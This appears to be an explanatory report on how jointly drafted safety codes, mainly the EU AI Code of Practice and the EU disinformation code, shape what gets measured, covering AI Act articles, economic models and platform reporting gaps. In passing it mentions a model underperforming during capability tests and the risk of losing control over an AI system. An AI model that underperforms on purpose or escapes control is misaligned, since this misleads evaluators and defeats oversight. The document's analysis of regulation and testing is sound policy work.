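# How drafting safety codes jointly with the regulated firms shapes what gets measured

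## What is a jointly drafted safety code, and what can it measure?

A jointly drafted safety code, also known as a co-regulatory code, is a set of commitments that the regulated firms help to write and that a public authority backs, approves or monitors. Regulators use these codes where technology changes faster than legislatures can amend statutes, and where firms know more about the technology than officials do. The European Union has two prominent examples. Online platforms agreed to the first, the Code of Practice on Disinformation (the disinformation code), in 2018. They agreed to a stronger version in 2022, which became a code of conduct in 2025 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The European Commission published the second, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU AI code), on 10 July 2025 for firms that develop AI models able to perform a wide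 range of tasks.

One criticism of joint drafting is that it favours obligations that are easy to measure and cheap to meet, so that catastrophic risks get too little attention. These are risks of mass death or comparably severe, hard-to-reverse harm, such as a biological attack or loss of control over an AI system. Whether the criticism is right depends partly on the law behind the code and partly on what such a code can measure.

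### Between self-regulation and legislation

A safety code is jointly drafted when the regulated firms take part in the drafting and a public authority backs the result. The firms' role varies. The platforms that signed the disinformation code wrote its commitments themselves, while thirteen independent experts wrote the EU AI code and AI firms commented on their drafts. Joint drafting differs from pure self-regulation, in which an industry writes its own rules, judges its own compliance and can drop the rules when they become inconvenient. It also differs from ordinary legislation, in which firms lobby from outside and are bound by the finished text even if they opposed all of it.

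The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has been in force since 1 August 2024. *Article 56*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out its rules on codes of practice. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, must "encourage and facilitate" the drawing up of codes, and it may invite all providers (firms that develop general-purpose AI models and put them on the market) to participate. Civil society groups, academics and independent experts "may support the process", which on paper is a smaller role than the providers have. Once a code is drafted, the Commission takes the opinion of the European AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, assesses whether the code covers the legal duties, and publishes its assessment. Each firm then decides whether to sign.

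The idea came from France, Germany and Italy, which wanted less legislation and in November 2023 proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for the makers of large AI models. Codes of practice entered the Act in the closed negotiations that followed. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) still treat codes and technical standards together as industry self-regulation. They warn that giving providers wide discretion and industry a part in setting standards could dilute the constraints on AI agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with little human oversight.

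"Self-regulation" only partly describes Article 56, because signing a code is voluntary but the Commission has a fallback power. If the drafters could not finish a code by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate, the Commission may write common rules itself through an implementing act, a binding measure on which a committee of member states votes. The firms therefore negotiate knowing that a code judged too weak could bring them rules they did not write. A firm that merely refuses to sign an adequate code does not trigger this power, and remains directly under the duties in the Act.

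### The duties that the EU AI code fills in

Every provider of a general-purpose model has paperwork to do under Article 53 of the Act, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. A provider must also keep technical documentation of how it trained and tested the model, unless the model is free and open-source and not among the most advanced. Providers of the most advanced models have four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 55* sets out:

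- to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures;
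- to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

The Act attaches no number to any of the four duties. It sets no pass mark for an evaluation and no ceiling on acceptable risk, and it doesn't define "adequate" cybersecurity. The code exists to fill these gaps, so whoever shapes it has a large say in what the duties mean in practice.

*Article 3*, point 65, in the European Commission's online text, defines "systemic risk". The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the businesses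 and people who use it.

This definition is broad. It covers an engineered pandemic and may also cover an erosion of rights in which no single case looks dramatic, without ranking one above the other. It also includes reasonably foreseeable harms that have not happened yet. The Act defines risk in general as a combination of probability and severity but doesn't choose a unit for either. The drafters of a code therefore have to decide which risks every firm must examine, and how.

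The Act leaves drafters even more room on numbers. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a figure, often with a target, that shows whether a firm has met a commitment. Under Article 56(4), the AI Office and the Board "shall aim to ensure" that codes contain commitments or measures, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". Under Article 56(5), signatories should report regularly on what they have done and on the outcomes, again measured against KPIs "as appropriate". These KPIs should reflect differences in the firms' size and capacity. This wording allows a code with no KPIs, and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had none.

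In the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 53*, paragraph 5 empowers the Commission to lay down measurement and calculation methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". It names two items from the Act's annex on documentation, the computing resources used in training and the energy the model consumes. Engineers already know how to count both. Article 55 gives the Commission no matching power over the measurement of systemic risk and only refers to state-of-the-art protocols. The preference for countable things was therefore in the statute before any firm commented on a draft code, which is a reason for caution in attributing every such preference in the code to joint drafting.

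### What a firm gains by signing

Signing a code has a narrow legal effect. Under Article 55(2), a provider may rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance" with the four duties until there is a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. A provider that meets a harmonised standard receives a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities presume it complies with the duties to the extent that the standard covers them. A code does not provide this presumption. Providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor follow a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 53(4) sets the same rules for the paperwork duties.

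Signing a code gives a firm a recognised way to argue that it has met its obligations, but the Commission can still find that the firm has breached the Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, states in recital 41 that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

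The same package abolished the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" across the Union. Some older wording remains and can mislead readers. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 117 Implementation of harmonised codes of practice by the EU Commission* mentions general validity, and Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved" code. Recital 41 of the amending regulation clarifies that providers should be able to rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The EU AI code passed that assessment on 1 August 2025.

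The Commission must also take commitments in codes of practice into account when it sets a provider's fine, according to its text of *Article 101*. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article does not specify whether commitments should raise or lower the fine. A firm that kept its commitments can cite them to argue for a lower fine, while one that signed and then ignored them might face a higher one.

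The other advantages come from how the Commission enforces the rules. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission commits to focusing its enforcement for signatories on whether they keep to the code. It also promises them "increased trust", but warns that a firm that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit for the duties in that chapter. On its main page about the code, the Commission promises signatories a lower administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in other ways. Non-signatories have to explain in a separate report how they intend to comply.

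Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model, impose fines and order a model off the market. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* nevertheless calls technical dialogue with providers the Commission's "first tool of choice", and reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the code. This makes the code's contents more important, because a regulator that checks signatories mainly against the code has less occasion to ask about a systemic risk the drafters left out, even though Article 55 still requires providers to address it.

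### Four kinds of measure

People often use "measurement" for very different kinds of checks in platform and AI codes, so it helps to sort the checks by what each one observes.

| Kind of measure | What it observes | Example from a platform | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation measure | Whether a policy, report or procedure exists | Published rules on political advertising | A safety framework on file with the AI Office |
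| Activity measure | How much the firm did | Posts removed in a quarter | Adversarial tests run before release |
| Model test | What an AI model can do or tends to do | Share of known rule-breaking posts that an automatic filter catches | How often a model gives correct help with a step in making a pathogen |
| Outcome measure | The harm itself, or its change over time | Share of the posts users see that contain false health claims | Deaths or injuries to which an AI system led |

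Documentation measures are good at showing that a procedure is missing, because a firm with no procedure for reporting incidents cannot be following one. But they reveal little about quality. For example, signatories of the EU AI code must submit to the European Commission a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the firm manages risk, and a Model Report on the individual model. Submitting the report on time is no evidence that its test results are good. Someone who knows what a good test looks like has to read it.

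Activity measures show how much work a firm did, but not what share of the problem it dealt with. Suppose users post 100,000 items that break a platform's rules and the platform removes 90,000 of them. In the next quarter, users post a million such items and the platform removes 180,000. Removals have doubled, but the number of items left online has risen from 10,000 to 820,000. Counts of AI tests have the same weakness, because a thousand easy attacks on a model may reveal less than ten by a skilled attacker.

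A model test can give warning before anyone comes to harm, which makes it especially valuable for catastrophic risks. If a model completes a dangerous task, the testers know it has the ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks it. The testers may have prompted the model badly or withheld tools that a real attacker would have, or the model may have underperformed. Even when a model has the ability, harm may not follow, because an attacker also needs materials, a laboratory and the will to act. The platform version has a similar limitation, since a filter that catches nearly every known kind of rule-breaking post may miss a new kind entirely.

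Outcome measures come closest to what the public cares about, and few measures work better for frequent harms. But it is often hard to tell what caused a change in outcomes. False health claims, for example, may become rarer because a platform's policy worked or because an epidemic ended. For catastrophic risks, the more basic problem is that a code that waited for the outcome would measure it too late. Years without a catastrophe are also weak evidence that the risk is low. If a catastrophe had a 26 per cent chance of happening each year, independently of other years, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of ten years without one (0.74¹⁰). Ten such years therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, a yearly risk of about one in four.

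Near misses could supply earlier evidence, but the Act's definition of a serious incident mostly excludes them. Article 3(49) covers only incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A code's drafters can ask for more than the Act requires, so their choices affect how near misses are treated.

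### Measurable, cheap and verifiable

People arguing about safety codes tend to conflate whether anyone can measure something, what the measurement costs the firm, and whether an outsider can check the result. The answer to one of these questions often doesn't determine the answers to the others.

A platform can count the posts it removes at little cost because its systems already log removals, but outsiders without access to the logs have to take the figure on trust. The share of misleading posts in users' feeds can also be measured, but this requires a proper sample and trained people paid to judge each post. Independent researchers can repeat that work if the platform gives them the data, though they then bear much of the cost. A published policy is one of the few items that can be measured cheaply and verified by outsiders. This helps explain why documentation measures are so common,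 but it doesn't show how much they improve safety.

One way to find out whether an AI model helps amateurs with dangerous biology is to give one group of volunteers the model and another group only ordinary resources, then compare how well they do on harmless stand-in tasks. Such a trial is expensive and slow, but it produces a real measurement that an independent team could repeat. By contrast, there is no agreed method for estimating the probability that a firm will lose control of a future model. A firm could publish a figure tomorrow at almost no cost, but nobody outside could tell whether the firm had estimated it carefully or picked a convenient number.

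Whether a result can be verified also depends on who wants to verify it. The Commission can require access to a model and fine a provider that refuses, so it has the legal power to check a firm's test results or arrange an external evaluation (a test by people independent of the firm). But under Article 55(3), confidentiality rules cover the information it obtains, including trade secrets. The AI Office may therefore be able to verify a result that a university researcher or a journalist cannot.

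These differences affect how much joint drafting can be blamed for a gap in a code. If a test is missing because nobody knows how to carry it out, a legislature working alone would have had to omit it too. If the test exists but is missing because it costs too much, or because the firms would not open their models to outsiders, the firms' part in the drafting becomes a plausible explanation.

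## Why would writing rules with the firms change what is measured?

Four hypotheses describe how joint drafting might change what a code measures. Under the measurability hypothesis, duties stay in the code when an inspector can check them. Under the cost hypothesis, drafters drop expensive duties because firms can refuse to sign. Under the existing-practice hypothesis, the code records what leading firms already do. Under the vagueness hypothesis, firms resist duties stated as numbers because a number can be used to prove a breach. The hypotheses can conflict, since the measurability hypothesis predicts more numbers in a code and the vagueness hypothesis predicts fewer.

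### Effort moves to the tasks that someone checks

The measurability hypothesis draws on the economics of contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them. One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In the model, the burden on the worker depends on the total attention given to all tasks. Rewarding one task therefore makes attention to the others more burdensome, and effort moves to the rewarded task.

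Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the contractor pays attention to detail, without which the job is worthless. If the homeowner offers any bonus for punctuality, the contractor puts all effort into punctuality. Under a flat fee, the contractor has no reason to favour either task, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split, as long as the contractor is willing to do some work without a bonus. The best contract of this type therefore contains no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

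For AI, this suggests that a code that punished firms for missing benchmark runs, but not for searching carelessly for new dangers, would draw staff away from the search. The remedy in the economic model is to weaken the incentive on the measured task, so adding KPIs could make the problem worse. Restrictions can also replace rewards. An employer who can't measure a salesperson's work well may forbid that person to sell competitors' products. Similarly, a code could forbid a firm to release an AI model before finishing a safety review, without trying to score the review.

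The result depends on the tasks competing for attention. If work on the measured task makes the unmeasured one easier, the model implies that the measured task should get a larger reward. Benchmark results might help in this way if they gave staff leads for the wider search.

If the hypothesis is right, duties backed by a document or an agreed test will survive from draft to draft, while duties that rest on judgement will disappear or shrink to a requirement to write something down. Rules written without the firms should have similar gaps.

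Joint drafting may widen these gaps because regulators depend on firms for information. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson argue in *Seeking Truth for Power* (2004) that firms usually gain by withholding useful information from a regulator, or by "not even generating" it, because the regulator could use it to justify stricter rules later. An AI firm that expects a reliable test for a dangerous capability to become a legal duty has a reason not to develop the test. The lack of a test would then look like a limit of the science, even though the firm had helped to cause it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that regulators can defer to firms without being corrupt, because officials find it hard not to rely on people who know more than they do.

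Evidence from public consultations is less clear-cut. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 US federal consultations about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that firms dominate public comments by flooding officials with evidence. It is weaker evidence about drafting meetings, where a firm's most valuable contribution may be unpublished results on its own models.

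A regulator may also accept a weaker measure so that staff keep reporting problems frankly within the firm. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) describes such a case. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required laboratories that tested drugs to set up internal quality assurance units. Companies objected that these units would stop writing frankly if the FDA read their reports. The FDA agreed not to request the findings in routine inspections and mainly checked that each unit had effective systems in place. It therefore relied largely on a documentation measure, but the units could keep telling managers about bad results.

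### Cost and the threat behind a code

A firm deciding whether to sign compares the code with what it expects to face otherwise. If it expects to face nothing, it has little reason to accept a costly duty. Ayres and Braithwaite observe that purely voluntary programmes stop many violations that lose a company money or cost nothing to stop, but that companies commonly ignore recommendations that ask for more.

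Their solution is a regulator that can escalate. Officials start at the bottom of an "enforcement pyramid" with persuasion. If that fails, they send a warning letter, then impose civil penalties, prosecute, suspend the firm's licence and finally revoke it. A second pyramid applies to a whole industry and rises from self-regulation to direct commands with automatic punishment. A single drastic sanction works less well, because firms know that officials will rarely dare to use it. A regulator with several steps can answer each refusal with a sanction that firms believe it will use, which gives them more reason to cooperate early.

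The evidence for this is hard to interpret. A study of ninety-six Australian agencies that Ayres and Braithwaite discuss found that some had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping production on oil rigs, but hardly ever used them. This could be because the threat of these powers deterred firms or because the regulators were timid.

Segerson and Miceli (1997) modelled the same bargain for pollution agreements in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*. They found that firms generally agree to cut more pollution when legislation is more likely. If it is likely enough, the agreed cut may reach the socially best level. With several firms, each may hope that the others will cut enough to prevent legislation, which makes an agreement less likely.

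Glachant (2004), in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, added lobbying and weak enforcement. The polluter keeps its promise only if

C(B) ≤ δ[C(L) + x(L)]

Here C(B) is the cost of the promised pollution cut B, and C(L) is the cost of the cut L that the legislature would impose. x(L) is what the firm would spend on lobbying to weaken that law. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, discounts a penalty that comes later. Agreeing saves the firm the lobbying money, so it may accept a promise stricter than the law it would otherwise face.

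In Glachant's model, the agreement always does better than legislation if enforcement is perfect. In reality, a regulator can often punish a broken promise only by going back to the legislature. Which does better then depends on how strongly legislators respond to lobbying and how heavily the firm discounts the future. A legislature that gives in easily to lobbying produces a weak law, but the prospect of a weak law also gives the firm little reason to keep its promise.

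If the cost hypothesis is right, then, expensive duties should disappear from a code when the threat is weak, even if they are measurable and worth their cost, and a stronger threat should bring some of them back. Under the AI Act, the Commission's fallback power threatens the industry as a whole more than any single firm that refuses to sign.

Strict duties can sometimes benefit firms, however. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, modelled developers of general-purpose AI together with the specialists who adapt it for particular uses. In their model, appropriate safety standards on both groups can leave both better off, because the standards commit each to safety work. Firms in that position might welcome a demanding code. But even agreements that raise firms' compliance costs may leave society worse off, a possibility Hansen could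 not rule out in a 1997 analysis of voluntary agreements with polluters.

### A worked example

The pollution models deal with one quantity, whereas a safety code has room for only some of many possible duties. The following example and its numbers are invented to illustrate the logic. A regulator is negotiating with one firm over four possible duties.

| Duty | Cost to the firm | Benefit to the public |
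|---|---:|---:|
| Publish a safety framework | 1 | 2 |
| Run benchmarks | 2 | 3 |
| Commission an external evaluation | 5 | 6 |
| Monitor outcomes | 8 | 12 |

The firm signs only if a package's total cost is no more than the cost it expects to bear without a deal. Among the packages the firm would sign, the regulator chooses the one with the greatest public benefit.

With a fallback of 3, the regulator gets the framework and the benchmarks, for a total benefit of 5. External evaluation and outcome monitoring are both worth more than they cost, but the firm would refuse either.

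With a fallback of 8, the regulator can have either the framework, the benchmarks and the external evaluation together, for a benefit of 11, or outcome monitoring alone, for a benefit of 12. It chooses outcome monitoring. A firm's veto therefore doesn't always favour the cheapest duties, because here the most expensive one replaces the other three.

Now suppose the regulator cannot verify the outcomes the firm reports, so the benefit of monitoring those outcomes falls from 12 to 2. The fallback is still worth 8, so the regulator switches to the other three duties.

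A regulator that did not need the firm's agreement could impose every duty whose benefit exceeded its cost. If it could verify outcomes, it would impose all four duties, at a total cost of 16 and a total benefit of 23. If it couldn't, it too would drop outcome monitoring, which would cost 8 and bring a benefit of only 2. In this example, the firm's veto produces the cost bias, and poor verification produces the measurability bias.

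The fallback can also be uncertain. Suppose the alternative is a law imposing all four duties, with a 50 per cent chance of passing. A firm that cares only about expected cost would treat this as a fallback of 8. If the chance fell to 3 in 16 and the text of the law stayed the same, the fallback would be 3, and the regulator could again get only the framework and the benchmarks.

The example assumes that the regulator knows the costs, but in practice it may have to ask the firm. With a fallback of 8, a firm that convinced the regulator that outcome monitoring would cost 9 could remove it from the code. The gap would then seem to be due to cost, but would be partly due to the firm's control of information.

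### Writing down what leading firms already do

Drafters short of time can borrow from the policies of the best-prepared firms, which are already written and which some firm has shown it can follow. The resulting duty costs that firm almost nothing extra, while its competitors may have to build the same system from scratch. Coglianese and colleagues note that regulation can benefit some firms by making it harder for competitors to enter the market. A leading firm may therefore support a duty that the industry as a whole would rather avoid.

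Copying can freeze methods as they were when the drafters wrote the text. Ayres and Braithwaite made this criticism of detailed government regulations, and expected firms to innovate more if each wrote its own rules. An industry-wide code falls between the two approaches, since firms help write it but the same text binds them all. The EU AI code's requirement that each firm write its own safety framework is closer to what they had in mind.

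Legislators can tell a regulator to demand more than current practice. Ayres and Braithwaite cite figures showing that American coal miners were three times as likely as British miners to die at work, and suggest that a statute could instruct the US mine safety agency not to accept the existing state of the art. Drafters could read the AI Act's phrase "state of the art" as either the best method known or the best method in use.

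The existing-practice hypothesis predicts that a code will closely resemble policies that leading firms published before drafting began and contain few tests that no firm was already running. The cost hypothesis often predicts the same thing, because a duty that a firm already performs adds little to its costs. The two hypotheses differ on duties that are new but cheap. These should stay in the code if firms object mainly to cost, but they should be rare if drafters mainly copy. Copying may still improve safety by raising the weakest firms to the leaders' level and by making it harder for the leaders to abandon their own policies.

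### Why firms might prefer vague wording

If a firm runs eight external tests a year, a breach is easy to prove when the code requires ten, but harder when it requires "appropriate" testing, because the firm can argue that eight was enough. Ayres and Braithwaite found this problem in corporate accounting, where many countries required accounts to be "true and fair". Prosecutors struggled because a company could usually find an eminent accountant who would call its methods acceptable.

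The vagueness hypothesis predicts that words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" will replace the specific numbers and deadlines in early drafts. It also suggests that firms will object more to targets than to counts. A platform that only has to report how many posts it removed cannot miss a target, although it can still breach its duty by reporting late or falsely. KPIs with thresholds should therefore disappear before KPIs without them.

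Legislatures wrote vague accounting standards because, according to Ayres and Braithwaite, no detailed rule would suit both a small family business and a multinational bank. Rules tailored to one firm can be more precise and easier to enforce. US coal mines, for example, could submit their own roof-support plans for government approval. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company was sentenced to 60 days in prison for failing to comply with a plan the company had helped write.

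Firms also have reasons to want precise duties. A firm that knows exactly how many tests it must run can budget for them and later show that it complied. Whether it asks for a number or resists one may depend on how sure it is that it can meet it. That is harder to judge for a new kind of model test than for a reporting deadline.

### The case for writing rules with the firms

The strongest reason to involve firms is that they may be the only source of the information officials need. When David Kessler, then head of the FDA, was building a case for regulating tobacco, his staff tried to find out whether manufacturers were adding nicotine to cigarettes. Coglianese and colleagues report that repeating the laboratory tests hundreds of times produced no useful result. Kessler found far better information inside the industry. Legal powers to demand documents only partly replace firms' cooperation,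 because officials must know what to ask for and firms tend to disclose only what is requested.

A cooperative firm can explain the background and answer follow-up questions. A regulator can also exploit differences between firms' interests. A company that can control a risk cheaply may gain by revealing it, since stricter rules would cost its competitors more. Coglianese and colleagues therefore argue that close contact with selected firms can serve the public, and that some of these discussions may need to be private. But privacy makes it harder for outsiders to see why a duty was removed from a draft.

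Joint drafting can also be faster. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a newly discovered industrial cause of cancer. A general rule may take years because officials must answer objections from every kind of business. If each firm must write its own rule, the willing firms can start following theirs at once while the regulator argues with the others. A single code for all signatories loses some of this speed, although drafters can usually amend it more easily than a statute.

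Compliance may improve as well, because managers find it harder to dismiss rules they helped to write. Firms' own inspectors can also look more closely than the state does. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, three inspectors from headquarters arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week, while the government sent one inspector for one day a year. Company inspectors could also test laboratory staff by slipping understrength samples into a production run, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do. These examples show that firms were capable of closer inspection, but not that they would act on what they found. Ayres and Braithwaite, who report both examples, would therefore require a company's compliance director to tell the regulator whenever managers overruled the compliance staff, and would make failure to do so a crime.

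Even Ayres and Braithwaite, who advocated firm-written rules, did not want every rule to be negotiable. They were content for each coal mine to propose its own plan for holding up the roof, but they wanted one national limit on the dust that miners breathe, with no bargaining by individual mines. They thought that a mine unable to meet the limit should close.

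## What did the EU disinformation code count, and what did the counts show?

The EU's disinformation code has gone through three versions since 2018, so it shows how the measures in a jointly drafted code change over time. Under the first version, each platform chose its own figures. The 2022 version added detailed indicators of what platforms do about disinformation and included a promise of a second set to show how much of it people see. Platforms have published many figures on their own actions, often with gaps. Figures on how much disinformation people see arrived late and on a small scale, and outside researchers have since produced the best ones.

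### The platforms' own figures, 2018 to 2020

In 2018 the Commission convened a forum with two groups. A Working Group of large platforms and advertising associations wrote the code, and a Sounding Board of media organisations, academics and civil society groups advised on it. In its opinion, published with the code that September, the Sounding Board harshly criticised the text, saying it had no measurable objectives or KPIs and therefore no way to monitor progress. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the following month.

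The code had fifteen commitments on advertising, political advertising, fake accounts and bots, tools for users, and help for researchers. Each signatory decided which commitments to accept and which of its policies would meet them, then reported on its own performance once a year.

The first reports counted actions the platforms took, and the totals were large. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), Facebook disabled 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019. Google removed more than 10.8 million YouTube channels in a year under its policy on spam, misleading content and scams, and Twitter challenged 126 million accounts in eight months. But these counts were mostly global, so nobody could tell how much of the work concerned the EU, and some mixed disinformation with ordinary spam and dishonest advertising.

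Some percentages were also hard to interpret. Facebook reported that, of the fake accounts it acted on in one quarter of 2020, it had found 99.6 per cent before any user reported them. This percentage covers only accounts that Facebook acted on, so fake accounts that everybody missed do not lower it.

The Commission also found that platforms had concentrated on "low-hanging fruit" when they stopped advertising money from reaching disinformation websites. They had mainly acted against imposter sites, which lie about who runs them or what they are for. It was unclear whether they had acted against sites that persistently published disinformation under their own names. The platforms seem to have chosen the easier part of the task, although targeting imposters also let them avoid judging whether articles were true.

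The code produced its most useful new data on political advertising. Platforms created public libraries of political adverts that researchers could search. Between March and September 2019, advertisers spent roughly €31.5 million on about 444,000 political adverts on Facebook in the EU. Adverts on social issues such as migration or climate were harder to track. The platforms had promised to work on a definition of these adverts, but only Facebook produced one.

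The signatories argued that KPIs had to be defined loosely because their businesses differed so much. The Commission accepted that real differences between services explained some of the differences in reporting, but not all. The European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), which brings together national media regulators, complained that platforms often gave totals for the whole EU, making it hard to judge the code's effect in any one country. Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA), a consultancy hired by the Commission, found that the code lacked clear, measurable KPIs for comparing platforms. The signatories had also promised to have an outside organisation review their reports, but never managed to engage one.

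### Two classes of indicator

The Commission's 2020 assessment proposed two classes of KPI. Service-level indicators would measure the results of each platform's policies, ideally against benchmarks and targets. For example, a platform could take a sample of known disinformation websites and report how users' engagement with them changed over time and how much advertising money the sites received. Structural indicators would measure how much disinformation circulated overall and whether the code affected it. VVA suggested recruiting a representative sample of users in each country and comparing how much of their news came from authoritative sources with how much came from sources of disinformation.

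The pandemic tested the 2018 code a second time, when platforms began to report monthly on their actions against false claims about COVID-19. In its guidance on strengthening the code, the European Commission (2021) called this a "stress test" and credited the code with helping platforms to respond quickly. But the data were still not always detailed enough to show how far platforms had carried out their commitments or what effect their actions had. The Commission therefore asked for both classes of indicator in a new code.

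The 2022 code was far more specific than the first. *But did they really?* (Mündges and Park, 2024) counts 44 commitments, which the code breaks down into 128 measures. Most measures come with reporting elements, which are either questions that platforms answer in words or service-level indicators that they report as numbers. For instance, one commitment is to give vetted researchers access to data. One measure under that commitment requires platforms to work with an independent body that vets the researchers, and to report how many research projects received data. The largest platforms report every six months on a common template, which media regulators drew up in consultation with the signatories.

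Firms had to agree to all of this, so joint drafting doesn't always produce vague duties. The threat of binding rules had also grown. In December 2020 the Commission had proposed the Digital Services Act, which would require very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission's guidance presented the new code as a way to prepare for it. The change therefore fits the prediction that a stronger threat leads to more demanding duties in a code, though two years of public criticism may have had the same effect.

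### How fake followers become a published figure

Measure 14.2 of the 2022 code deals with manipulative tactics. The reporting template lists twelve of them, including fake accounts, fake followers and influencers who hide that someone is paying them. Platforms have to give figures on their action against these tactics in each member state. In Microsoft's first report, the figure for fake followers on LinkedIn came about as follows:

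1. LinkedIn identified some accounts as fake.
2. It reported the total under the heading for fake accounts.
3. From this total, it picked out the accounts that had followed a LinkedIn profile or page.
4. It reported the number of these accounts as its figure for fake followers.

Mündges and Park point out that this method counts a fake account only once, even if it followed many pages. Suppose LinkedIn caught 10,000 fake accounts in a country, and 6,000 of them had followed 50 pages each. The pages would have gained 300,000 fake followers in total, but LinkedIn would publish a figure of 6,000.

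Like other activity measures, even an accurate count would need a denominator. A reader would need the total number of fake followers, including those LinkedIn missed, to judge how well it catches them, and the total number of followers, real and fake, to judge how badly the fake ones distort the apparent popularity of pages.

The two denominators are missing for different reasons. A platform can't directly count accounts that nobody has found, although it could estimate their number by closely checking a random sample of accounts. The total number of followers is already in the platform's own database, so limits of measurement can't explain why it is absent.

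Even a figure with a denominator may not be useful. TikTok reported that fake accounts made up 0.0067 per cent of its monthly active users, while Meta reported about 5 per cent on its own platforms. On a service with 100 million users, TikTok's rate would mean 6,700 fake accounts and Meta's would mean 5 million. Mündges and Park call TikTok's number implausibly low. The two rates are comparable only if both companies define fake accounts in the same way and look equally hard for them.

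### What the reports left out

Mündges and Park graded the first set of reports under the 2022 code. The reports came out in early 2023 and totalled 859 pages. For each measure, two coders independently noted whether the platform had left out explanations or data, and scored the response as poor (1), adequate (2) or good (3). The two lead authors settled disagreements. Mündges and Park calculated scores for the six sections of the code that deal with platforms' actions, but not for the three on how to monitor the code.

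| Company | Measures with missing explanations | Measures with missing data | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Google | 44% | 53% | 2.1 |
| TikTok | 43% | 50% | 2.0 |
| Meta | 52% | 65% | 2.0 |
| Microsoft | 54% | 59% | 1.9 |
| Twitter | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |

Twitter's report contained many empty sections, and the company left the code in May 2023. In the other four reports, 58 per cent of the measures that called for numbers were missing at least some of them.

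The gaps were largest where the data would have been most revealing. In the section on manipulation, which includes fake accounts and followers, 94 per cent of the relevant measures had missing or unsuitable data, as did 89 per cent in the section on helping researchers. No data were missing from the section on political advertising, but three of the five companies had opted out of most of it, saying they banned such adverts. Mündges and Park did not test whether the bans worked, but they note that earlier research had found TikTok's enforcement inadequate.

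Many of the written answers did not address the question. When asked what it did to improve users' media literacy and critical thinking, Instagram described a campaign that taught young people about privacy settings and screen time. Meta wrote "we know this program is working" about its labels for fact-checked posts, but gave little evidence.

These scores measure how well companies reported, not how well they dealt with disinformation. A company could earn a 3 by fully describing a weak programme, and the first reports may also have been worse than later ones. Still, the study shows that including an indicator in a code does not guarantee that companies will report the number. The signatories had accepted the indicators, but in 2023 nobody could fine them for leaving cells blank, and the code did not specify which public body should check the reports.

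### How six areas became two

Structural indicators had a slower start. Under Commitment 41 of the 2022 code, signatories promised to develop them and publish a first measurement within nine months. Platforms were to supply the data, and the other signatories were to do the measuring.

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded network of researchers and fact-checkers, presented a proposal in September 2022. As Nenadić, Brogi and colleagues (2024), in *Structural Indicators of the Code of Practice on Disinformation*, recount, it covered six areas:

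- the prevalence of disinformation;
- its sources;
- its audience;
- the money people make from it;
- platforms' work with fact-checkers and spending on them;
- platforms' spending on carrying out the code.

To measure prevalence, EDMO wanted platforms to provide random samples of public posts from each member state. Posts with more views would be more likely to be chosen, so that the samples would reflect what people saw.

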